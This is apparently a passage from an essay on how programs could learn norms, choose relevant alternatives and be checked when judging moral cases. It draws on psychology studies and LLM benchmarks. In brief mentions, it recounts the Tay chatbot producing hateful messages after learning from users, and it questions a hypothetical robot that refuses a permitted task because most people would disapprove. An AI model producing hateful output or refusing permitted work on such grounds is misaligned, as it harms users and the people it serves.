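The default matters just as much when nobody disputes the options. Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. On another day he thinks of tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases can have the same causal structure and utilities, yet most Americans would say that he harmed only the waiter. Beckers and colleagues explain this by the default, because an American waiter can expect a tip and Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs. In a European country where people don't usually tip, the default is no tip, so Batman doesn't harm the waiter. Robin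 would also have a complaint if he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season.

Beckers and colleagues deliberately give no recipe for choosing the default. They consider it an advantage that their definition shows exactly where two people disagree, for example about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life. That is reasonable for a definition, but a program that has to reach a verdict needs a way to choose the default. In the waiter example, the default comes from a local norm.

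Simpler rules for choosing the comparison also have counterexamples. Richens, Beard and Thompson use a default action, such as following clinical guidelines, instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this rule, a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, terrible allergic reaction has done no harm, because she took the default action. Another rule compares an act only with what the person would otherwise have done. If the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both, this rule implies that Batman has no grounds for complaint.

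A longer list of alternatives is not always better. If Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river, and the only alternative is letting Betty drown, the rescue did no harm. If the list also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, whether Veronica did harm depends on which alternative is the default. A language model asked for alternatives would probably suggest the gentler rescue because it is easy to describe, whether or not anyone could have managed it in that river.

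### Which alternatives come to mind

People rarely work through such lists. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue that an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it happens. Some features of the event are mutable, meaning that people can easily imagine them being different. An event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come readily to mind.

In one experiment, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck through a red light. In one version, Jones had left work at his usual time but taken an unusual route. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. Participants completed the sentence "If only …" as his family might have done. Of the answers that mentioned his route or departure time, more than 80% changed the unusual one back to normal. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated, with 684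 participants across two studies, the related finding that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows a departure from routine.

These habits are a poor guide to blame. Jones was not careless to enjoy the view on his way home, and neither choice made a drugged driver more likely. A program that selected alternatives the same way would focus on whatever was unusual about the victim's day.

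Hitchcock and Knobe's theory gives norms a larger role. They argue that people combine two kinds of normality, what usually happens and what ought to happen. People imagine abnormal events replaced by more normal ones, but seldom the reverse. In one example, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

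On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. Professors in the story routinely take pens, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the experiment measured judgements about causes, not which alternatives people had in mind, and some participants may have been answering a question about blame. McDonald (2024) also argues in *Norms in Actual Causation* that such judgements are not good evidence that causation itself depends on norms. A builder doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the judgements of a program that ignored the rule about pens would differ from most people's either way.

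Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful as well as common. Things that usually happen are likely to happen again, so it makes sense to plan for them. And someone who wants to prevent a bad outcome wants to do it without breaking some other rule.

Norms may even limit what people regard as possible. In experiments that Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman published in 2017, people were more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to reflect. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* makes a similar point with the example of someone planning a free evening, who may consider a walk, a film or a visit to a friend but wouldn't be thought unimaginative for not considering burning parked cars.

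Such a filter saves effort, but a program should not copy it completely. PERSONATE's answer about Amy depended on a theft she avoided, and a program that never considered the theft could not credit her for avoiding it.

The relevant alternatives also depend on the kind of verdict. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* found that people think someone can be morally required to do something they are unable to do, but that ability makes a large difference to blame. If Nadia spent the month in hospital with nobody to send, most people would presumably still say that she ought to have returned the ladder, but would not blame her for keeping it. A program that deleted every option she could not take would be right about blame but wrong about what she ought to have done.

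Thinking about an alternative can change a moral judgement even when it adds no information. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) describes a 2014 study by Heather Lench and colleagues, in which a man on a bridge throws a brick onto a road where he can't see it land. People recommended a harsher punishment if the brick injured somebody, but became more lenient after imagining how the injury might not have happened. The man was equally reckless in every version, and 90% of people say in polls that luck should never matter morally.

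Lawyers could exploit this. Gerstenberg warns that a jury may find a simulation of how a crash would have unfolded without speeding very convincing, even though the lawyers could have constructed 100 scenarios with different endings. He suggests that each side's expert run many simulations and report how uncertain the result is. That would help, but somebody would still have to choose what varies between simulations.

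### A possible circle

The waiter and the pens suggest that choosing alternatives requires norms. Yet a program may also need alternatives in order to learn norms, which raises the possibility that it could never start. The argument goes as follows:

1. To judge an act, a program has to compare it with the relevant alternatives.
2. To tell which alternatives are relevant, it needs norms.
3. If nobody writes the norms by hand, it has to learn them from what people do and say.
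4. What people do is evidence of a norm only if the program knows what they could have done and avoided.
5. So the program needs norms to find alternatives, and alternatives to learn norms.

The second premise is too strong, because a program can dismiss an alternative with weaker gravity on physical grounds, without any norms. The fourth premise covers only what people do, but people also state norms and give verdicts. A program can learn from "You shouldn't take your neighbour's things without asking" without working out what anyone avoided. The circularity is therefore mainly a problem for norms that nobody bothers to state, which are also the norms for which a program most needs evidence from behaviour.

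One possible solution is to start with a small set of norms. If a builder gives the program a norm against stealing, the program can, as PERSONATE did, search for occasions when somebody could have stolen but did not. It may then detect that the same people also avoid reading each other's letters, but only if reading the letters is on its list of options. A norm about stealing may not add that option. The starting set also reflects the views of whoever wrote it.

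Another approach is to start with statistical normality, which a program can estimate by counting. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people use each kind of normality as a rough guide to the other. We predict others will do what is best, and we assume an option people often choose can't be very bad. Counting works for Mr Jones's route but fails for the pens, because the professors' bad habit is statistically normal. It would fail more seriously in a society with a cruel custom. Reporting bias also distorts the counts if they come from text.

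A program could also learn norms and alternatives together, revising its guesses about each in the light of the other. Suppose it watches a meeting at which one biscuit is left on the plate. At first it puts the odds that there is a norm against taking the last biscuit at 1 to 20. It assumes that 90% of people leave the biscuit if there is such a norm and 40% leave it if there is not. If five people independently leave it, the odds become:

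(1/20) × (0.9/0.4)⁵ ≈ 2.9

That is a probability of about 74%. The program can now count taking the last of something as a relevant alternative in other cases, such as when a driver leaves the last parking space for somebody else. Each norm it learns suggests new alternatives, which provide evidence for further norms.

This seems the best of the three replies, because the program can correct a poor starting point. But five people on diets would have produced the same evidence. The program can also update its odds only if "take the biscuit" is on its list of options. Two programs that start with different lists could therefore learn different norms, each consistent with the program's evidence.

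In practice, a builder can take a very large starting set of norms from a language model, so the circle is an obstacle mainly in settings that few people have written about, such as a new kind of workplace, and for options that hardly anyone thinks of.

### Building the choice into a system

Psychologists have already identified many of the features that affect these judgements, so a builder could give a program a checklist. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 206 stories from 24 papers in cognitive science and had two experts mark the relevant factors in each. In 144 stories the question is whether somebody or something caused an outcome, and the factors include whether an event was normal and whether the norm was statistical or prescriptive. The other 62 are moral dilemmas, with five factors:

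| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Causal role | The harm is a means to the good result, or a side effect |
| Evitability | The harm was avoidable, or would have happened anyway |
| Personal force | The person uses physical force, such as pushing somebody, or does not |
| Beneficiary | The act helps the person who performs it, or only others |
| Target | The act is directed at the source of the danger, or at its potential victims |

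Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story and asked language models the same questions. They sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4 agreed with people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories, because 29 of the 62 were ambiguous. GPT-4 was better at telling the clear cases apart.

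Nie and colleagues also measured how much each factor changed how often people and models answered yes. An abnormal event made people about 25 percentage points more likely to call something a cause. Abnormality had an even larger effect on one version of GPT-3.5, but no effect on the smaller models. People prefer harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but no model's answers clearly showed this preference.

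After seeing a few examples, an older version of GPT-3.5 could identify the factors in a story fairly well, with 85.5% accuracy on the causal factors and 70.9% on the moral ones. So recognising a factor and weighing it as people do are separate abilities. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores may be a poor guide to current models. Psychologists wrote the stories to test one difference at a time, and the stories already describe the alternatives, so *MoCa* tests whether a model can use a relevant alternative but not whether it can find one.

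Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, in *Off The Rails* (2023), had GPT-4 write the stories, but first fixed the alternatives with a causal diagram. The diagram sets whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would happen anyway, and whether the person causes it or fails to prevent it. These eight combinations, applied to 50 scenarios, produced 400 test items. In one, a planner called Jake has to decide whether to demolish a historic building to make way for a hospital. The story includes a statement that the building will stay if he does not order the demolition. To make a harm unavoidable, GPT-4 adds somebody else who would cause it regardless of what the main character does.

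Two of the researchers checked the items and judged that about 90% had the intended structure. A hundred people then rated items from ten of the scenarios. They attributed more intention to the character when the harm was a means, and slightly more when it was avoidable. But none of the three factors clearly affected what people found permissible, contrary to earlier research. Fränken and colleagues suspect that differences in severity hid the effects. The harms that GPT-4 wrote as means ranged from demolishing a building to killing a child, and averaged 4.1 out of 5 for severity, against 2.8 for side effects. When the researchers controlled for severity, they found that people judged unavoidable harm slightly more permissible than avoidable harm. A later version of the work, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), reports that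 the factors do influence moral judgements in both people and models.

The diagrams let researchers control what would have happened otherwise, which they cannot do with free-form stories from a forum. But the diagrams also limit Jake to two options. Most people would want to know whether the hospital could go somewhere else, and the template cannot represent that.

*CMoralEval* (2024), a Chinese test of moral judgement, has a language model write more of the options. Annotators worked with ChatGPT to turn television programmes and reports of misconduct into scenes, including some in which somebody has a good reason to break a rule of thumb. ChatGPT then wrote one action that follows basic moral principles, one that openly violates them, and one that continues the story without an obvious moral slant. This gives a program more to compare, but the format requires one good option and one bad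 one, whatever the scene.

A language model can also propose its own alternatives while it is judging a case. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, prompted a model called Flan-PaLM to do this in five steps:

1. Ask as many detailed counterfactual questions about the case as possible.
2. Answer them, and point out any moral conflicts.
3. Summarise whether the person did something wrong, and why.
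4. Choose the best of several such summaries.
5. Give a verdict.

The method was tested on pairs of short scenarios, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and in the suburbs. The model had to identify which of the two, if either, was clearly wrong by ordinary American standards.

| Prompt | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 57% | 68% |
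| Think step by step | 53% | 75% |
| Ask counterfactual questions | 66% | 73% |

The counterfactual questions helped most when the model had no examples to follow. With five examples, ordinary step-by-step reasoning did slightly better. When Ma and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers, counterfactual questions did better, scoring 80% against 79% for step-by-step reasoning. They acknowledge testing only one model on one task.

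The method seems to have helped because the model's questions brought in facts that the scenario left out. For a scenario in which somebody cuts many children's hair, the model asked why the person did it and whether the children were happy with the result. None of these questions raised anything else the person could have done. A builder could change the prompt to ask for other actions. For Bob's car, a current model would very likely suggest braking, but it might also suggest a dozen manoeuvres that no car could complete in eight seconds. Asking for as many ideas as possible does not separate the feasible ones from the impossible ones.

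## Checking the knowledge that has been acquired

Some of the manoeuvres that a language model suggests for Bob's car will be impossible, and somebody has to find them before a program relies on them. Norms and verdicts need checking too. Different tests catch different mistakes, and the easiest test is to read some of the items.

### Auditing a sample

Suppose a builder has collected 1,000,000 rules. She draws 400 at random, checks them and finds 20 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

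1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

The true rate is therefore probably between 2.9% and 7.1%, or about 29,000 to 71,000 wrong rules. The margin of error would be almost the same for a collection ten times as large. To halve it, she would have to check four times as many rules.

She learns little from this about rare but serious mistakes. Most of the 20 wrong rules may be harmless, such as one requiring dinner guests to bring flowers. Suppose none of the 400 is dangerous. If a share *p* of the whole collection were dangerous, the chance of finding no dangerous rule in a sample of 400 would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 0.75%, so the collection could still contain up to about 7,500 dangerous rules.

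If only 100 of the million rules were dangerous, she would have to check about 30,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Searching for them deliberately makes more sense, for example by pulling out every rule that mentions medicine, fire or children, though this finds only the kinds of danger she has thought of.

Checkers miss errors too. If two people check the same 400 rules independently, the builder can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Say one finds 16 wrong rules, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second checker found three-quarters of the errors the first one found, so her 15 are probably about three-quarters of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 19, so they probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for anyone to see. As the checks on NormBank showed, people from different backgrounds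 also may not agree that a rule is wrong.

### Rewording the case

A program can contain a sound rule and still apply it erratically. To find out, a builder can change how a case is told, leave the facts alone, and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, which fall into three groups:

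- Surface: remove a sentence, change a trivial detail, or add one, such as the weather that day.
- Point of view: retell the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases.
- Persuasion: add a remark that favours one side, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then gave 129,156 verdicts. The options were to blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or to decline to decide. Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so the researchers ran each original post three times and used the most common verdict for comparison.

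| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (at least one of three runs differed) | 8.3% |
| Surface | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface changes as noise. However, the 8.3% is the share of posts on which any of the three runs differed, and a single repeat run would differ less often. Surface changes may therefore have a small effect beyond noise, but the effect of point of view is clear either way.

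Verdicts that blamed the other party changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for those that blamed the writer, 50.6% for those that blamed everyone, and 54.0% for those that blamed no one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 12.4%. Over half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and even if all the rest had changed only 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be about 18%. The paper also gives a different figure, 30.2%, for verdicts that blamed no one. The order of the four rates is probably more reliable than their exact sizes, and it makes sense because a verdict is easier to change when nobody clearly did wrong.

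In one such case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to give her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him. This change is not obviously a mistake, because people might also trust a man less for insisting on his innocence.

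How the researchers asked for a verdict affected the answers more than most of the rewriting did. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed. When they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which usually holds a developer's standing instructions, 22.5% changed. Without instructions, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and the share of answers that blamed the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This last comparison is rough because another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts, a task on which two people agreed only 66.1% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

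All these models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The rewrites may also have changed some of the facts. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. By the same calculation as for the dangerous rules, up to about 3% could still be faulty, or some 900 of the nearly 30,000 rewritten posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that changing the point of view can subtly alter what a story implies about intentions.

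Stable verdicts prove little by themselves, because a program that answered "wrong" to everything would be perfectly stable. A builder also needs to test small changes that *should* reverse the verdict. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, wrote such changes for a sample of the Moral Stories, often altering only three to five words. The accuracy of a program trained on those stories fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%, about the same as guessing. Replacing the norm with a misleading one still left accuracy at 98.8%. The program may hardly have been using the norm, which would fit Emelin and colleagues' finding that the consequences alone were nearly enough to predict the answer. But one person wrote the changes and decided which verdicts they should reverse, and the program belongs to an older generation.

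The same approach can test reasons as well as verdicts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model picks out the same morally relevant features after an irrelevant change. This avoids using a second language model to mark the answers. Nobody has established that the second model is any better at recognising those features.

### Looking inside the model

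A model may pass all these tests by copying patterns from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues look beyond a model's verdicts and score whether it identifies the relevant features, weighs them sensibly and notices when information is missing. This is a better test, but the model still gives all its reasons as text, and it could imitate those too.

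Researchers can instead examine the calculations that produce a verdict. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Earlier work had found components that affect how a model completes a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Such a component could be responding to the sentence's moral subject, to its call for a judgement of somebody's conduct, or to the word "morally", so its effect on the completion is not enough to call the component moral.

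To separate the possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, and kept 227 that five annotators had confirmed. Some pairs differ morally, some differ by another standard, and some only describe better and worse things, such as harvests.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
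| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Manners | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |

They showed each pair to the models with and without "morally" at the end, and measured the part that each attention head played:

1. Run the model on the worse version, and record how far it prefers words such as "right" to words such as "wrong".
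2. Run it again, but replace the output of one head with that head's output for the better version.
3. Record how far the preference moves. This is the head's effect.
4. Repeat for every head, and divide each effect by the sum of all the effects, ignoring plus and minus signs. This gives the head's share.

The researchers had used an earlier set of phrases to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specifically moral. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral differences as for the other standards, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Switching the heads off removed 23% of the models' preference for the better version in moral pairs and 28% in the others. The heads therefore contribute about as much to judgements about tents and party manners as to moral ones.

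The researchers also examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that a second program learns to pick out. The supposedly moral features mostly responded to the word "morally". When that word came next, they were 70–99% as active for a harvest "after a season of steady rain" as for a moral phrase. Without it, their activity on moral phrases fell to 1–33% of its previous level. An alarm for moral questions based on such a feature would therefore mostly detect the word "morally". The features give only a partial picture, though, because they captured little of the difference between the two versions of each pair.

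The models still seem able to recognise a moral question. When asked what kind of matter a phrase was, they gave the annotators' answer 81–92% of the time, against 20% by chance. The researchers also removed the internal signal associated with moral words from eight of the models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2–11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

A builder who adjusts these heads to make a model stricter about cruelty will probably make it stricter about etiquette as well. The experiment cannot show whether the shared heads produce good judgments, and psychologists still disagree about whether people have separate mental mechanisms for morality. The experiment also used short phrases rather than conversations, and much smaller models than the ones most people use.

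### Comparing with different populations

None of the checks so far determines whose judgements the program should match. American workers and Reddit users supplied many of the collections, so a program can do well on them and still give poor advice elsewhere.

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' advice with that of the three-guest panel on *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme that discusses listeners' dilemmas. In one dilemma, a woman's partner, Finn, keeps meeting his former girlfriend Pia and mentions it only when asked. The researchers collected 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes and gave each one to several models with nothing to suggest a test. A separate model then listed what each answer recommended or advised against, and Gemma 3 matched these items with the panel's. Gemma 3 was also one of the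 models being tested, so its score may be slightly too high.

Two scores measure agreement between the panel and a model. Stated agreement is the number of matching items on which both sides give the same advice, divided by the total number of items on the two lists. Explicit agreement excludes items that only one side mentions. Suppose the panel and a model each list four items about Finn. Both recommend telling him that the secrecy hurts and asking to meet Pia. The panel advises against asking him to stop seeing her, while the model recommends it. Each side's fourth item has no match.

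- Stated agreement: 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25
- Explicit agreement: 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67
- Average: 0.46

By this formula, two identical lists of four would score 0.5 for stated agreement and 0.75 on average, so the average is not a percentage of agreement. Mistral Small 3.2 scored highest, at 0.568. Gemma 3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.516 and 0.522, and a model from a Danish company scored lowest, at 0.484.

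Mistral Small may not have the best knowledge of Denmark. Its advice was shorter and vaguer than the larger Mistral model's, and "talk to him" matches more of what a panel might recommend than a detailed plan does. Kostiuk and colleagues did not test whether the final scores agree with people's own ratings of the advice. The panel also isn't a cross-section of Denmark, since producers choose entertaining dilemmas and guests may avoid unpopular opinions on air. The study covers only one country. Comparing populations would require panels elsewhere to discuss the same dilemmas, so the researchers plan to remove the Danish details.

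Averaging judgements from several populations can hide the differences a builder wanted to find. Suppose 900 people in a town and 100 in a village judge whether Nadia may take a neighbour's ladder without asking. If 10% of the townspeople and 90% of the villagers think she may, only 180 of the 1,000 approve, so the pooled verdict is "wrong". A program that always gives this verdict agrees with 82% of the participants but only 10 of the 100 villagers. The builder cannot see this from the overall score, so she has to report the two groups separately, and to do that she has to know which groups to look for.

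Disagreement within a single group can disappear in the same way. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that language models matched people's verdicts well on dilemmas where most people agreed, but did not reproduce the range of opinion where people were divided. The models' answers also drew on a narrower set of values than people's did.

Training can make this worse by turning a small majority into near-unanimity. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward, using a reward formula fitted to people's preferences. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the usual formula gives A a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. In the standard theory, training then changes the model's odds of giving A as follows:

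new odds = old odds × e^(*β* × reward advantage)

A larger *β* lets training move the model further from its original behaviour. If the model begins with even odds between A and B and *β* is 10, the new odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of A, so it gives A 88% of the time. If *β* is 30, it gives A 99.8% of the time, even though 45% of people prefer B.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what else such training does, using everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six of these contrasts. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

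With more training, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer the other side would choose. Training the Llama models to identify both sides' answers raised their success at both tasks from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their original leaning. Some of this recovery may have come from the similarity between the two tasks' instructions.

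Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one side only, and do not claim that commercial models have lost as much. But their result suggests a test for anyone building a model. The builder should ask the model both what it thinks of taking the ladder and what people in the village would think, then compare the second answer with what the villagers actually said. She should repeat the test after every round of training, because a model that passed earlier may have lost the ability.

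### What makes a verdict correct

Even a program that predicted every village's opinions perfectly might be wrong about what Nadia should do, because the villagers might be wrong. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a program which learns only from data can be right only by luck:

1. The program's moral beliefs depend entirely on its training data.
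2. If the data had supported the opposite beliefs, it would have acquired those instead.
3. So when its beliefs are true, this is because the data happened to be good.

Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from the people who wrote to it, soon began producing hateful messages, and lasted less than a day. Cleaning the data would have helped Tay, but in Olson's view it would only have made the program luckier.

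He proposes that a program should also have some basic moral principles that data cannot override, such as a principle against harming others, so that it could check what it learns against them. For example, if a stranger claims that some group of people deserves hatred, the program can record the claim as evidence of what the stranger's society believes but still reject it.

Olson also suggests a test, adapted from research on how children distinguish morality from convention. A builder trains the program on ordinary judgements, then on a second set with the verdicts reversed, and asks the original questions again. The program should change its view of wearing shorts to a funeral, because customs could have been different, but not its view of hitting people with a bat. It should be able to trace its objection to the bat back to a basic principle.

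This would be a useful test of whether hostile users can corrupt a program, but it is less convincing as a test of moral knowledge. Somebody has to choose the basic principles, and if they choose badly, the program will pass the test by keeping their mistake. A Roman engineer might have included the right to own slaves, and the program would then have rejected every argument for abolition as bad data. Olson accepts that critics could see the principles as just the opinions of the people who encode them, but he replies that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society.

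The argument rests on the gap between "is" and "ought", which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. The fact that 82% of people disapprove of taking the ladder does not imply that Nadia ought to leave it alone. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as "people ought to avoid what most others disapprove of". No survey, however large, can establish this premise, because it is itself about what people ought to do. The gap is a problem for people as well as programs. Most of us learned our first norms from our parents, and we might have learned worse ones from crueller parents.

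One reply is that a program can predict moral judgements without endorsing them. If Nadia has just moved to the village, she may want to know whether her neighbours will mind, and a good prediction helps her whether or not they are right. The program's builder can also check the prediction by asking the neighbours. A program used this way should word its output as a prediction, not as a bare verdict like Delphi's. Olson's own distinction between what a population thinks and what the program should conclude allows this use.

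The reply works as long as a person decides what to do with the prediction. If a robot refuses to fetch the ladder because most people would disapprove, its builder has in effect adopted the extra premise that the robot should follow the majority. That policy may be sensible in this case, but the builder has to defend it with moral arguments, because the accuracy of the predictions can't justify it.

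### Checking what would have happened

A builder can compare a claim about what people think with what they say. But there is no record to compare with "if Priya had braked, she would have stopped in time", because she didn't brake. The builder can check such a claim indirectly in three ways.

She can ask experts. Suppose two accident investigators independently judge 100 claims of this kind and agree on 85. If each accepts 80% of the claims, they would agree on 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is therefore:

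(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

That agreement is only moderate, although 85% sounded high. Even strong agreement would not prove the claims true, since both investigators may have learned the same mistaken rule. Hiding how each accident ended helps keep hindsight from influencing them. It also helps to mix in some cases from a test track where the builder knows the answer.

Simulation is more precise when the question is physical. Stopping distance is roughly:

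distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8)

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, Priya would need about 17 metres to stop on a dry road (friction 0.7) and about 61 metres on ice (friction 0.1). The uphill slope would shorten both distances. If she had 25 metres, the claim is probably true on a dry road and false on ice. The builder can run the calculation many times with different values for friction and reaction time to find out which matters more and what to investigate.

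A simulation depends on its assumptions, so it should first reproduce something that did happen, such as the path of the runaway van. It also needs to be independent of the claim it tests, because a language model that wrote both could put the same false belief about ice in each. No formula like this exists for predicting whether Nadia's neighbour would have forgiven her if she had apologised.

The remaining method is to find matched cases, in which somebody in nearly the same situation took the other option. If 40 drivers braked on the same hill in similar weather and 34 stopped in time, that supports the claim about Priya. But drivers tend to brake when they can see they have room, so these cases may have been easier than hers. The 85% success rate is also an average, and even a perfectly accurate average may not show what would have happened to one person, as with the walker whom nobody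 warned about the falling rocks.

Liga and colleagues used a textual version of matching to compare driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. The models' verdicts were often harsher when the child was at risk. Pairs like these test whether a particular fact changes a verdict, but they cannot show whether the child would have been hurt.

Matched cases are more useful for checking a whole collection of claims than for checking a single claim. The builder can take 200 reports in which the driver braked, remove the endings, and have the program predict them. If it gives a 90% chance of stopping in 50 of these cases, about 45 of those drivers should have stopped. If only 30 did, the program is overconfident, and she should lower its confidence in similar claims about drivers who swerved. If the experts disagree, the simulation depends on unmeasured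 ice, and no close match exists, she should store the outcome as unknown so that the program does not blame Priya based on a guess.
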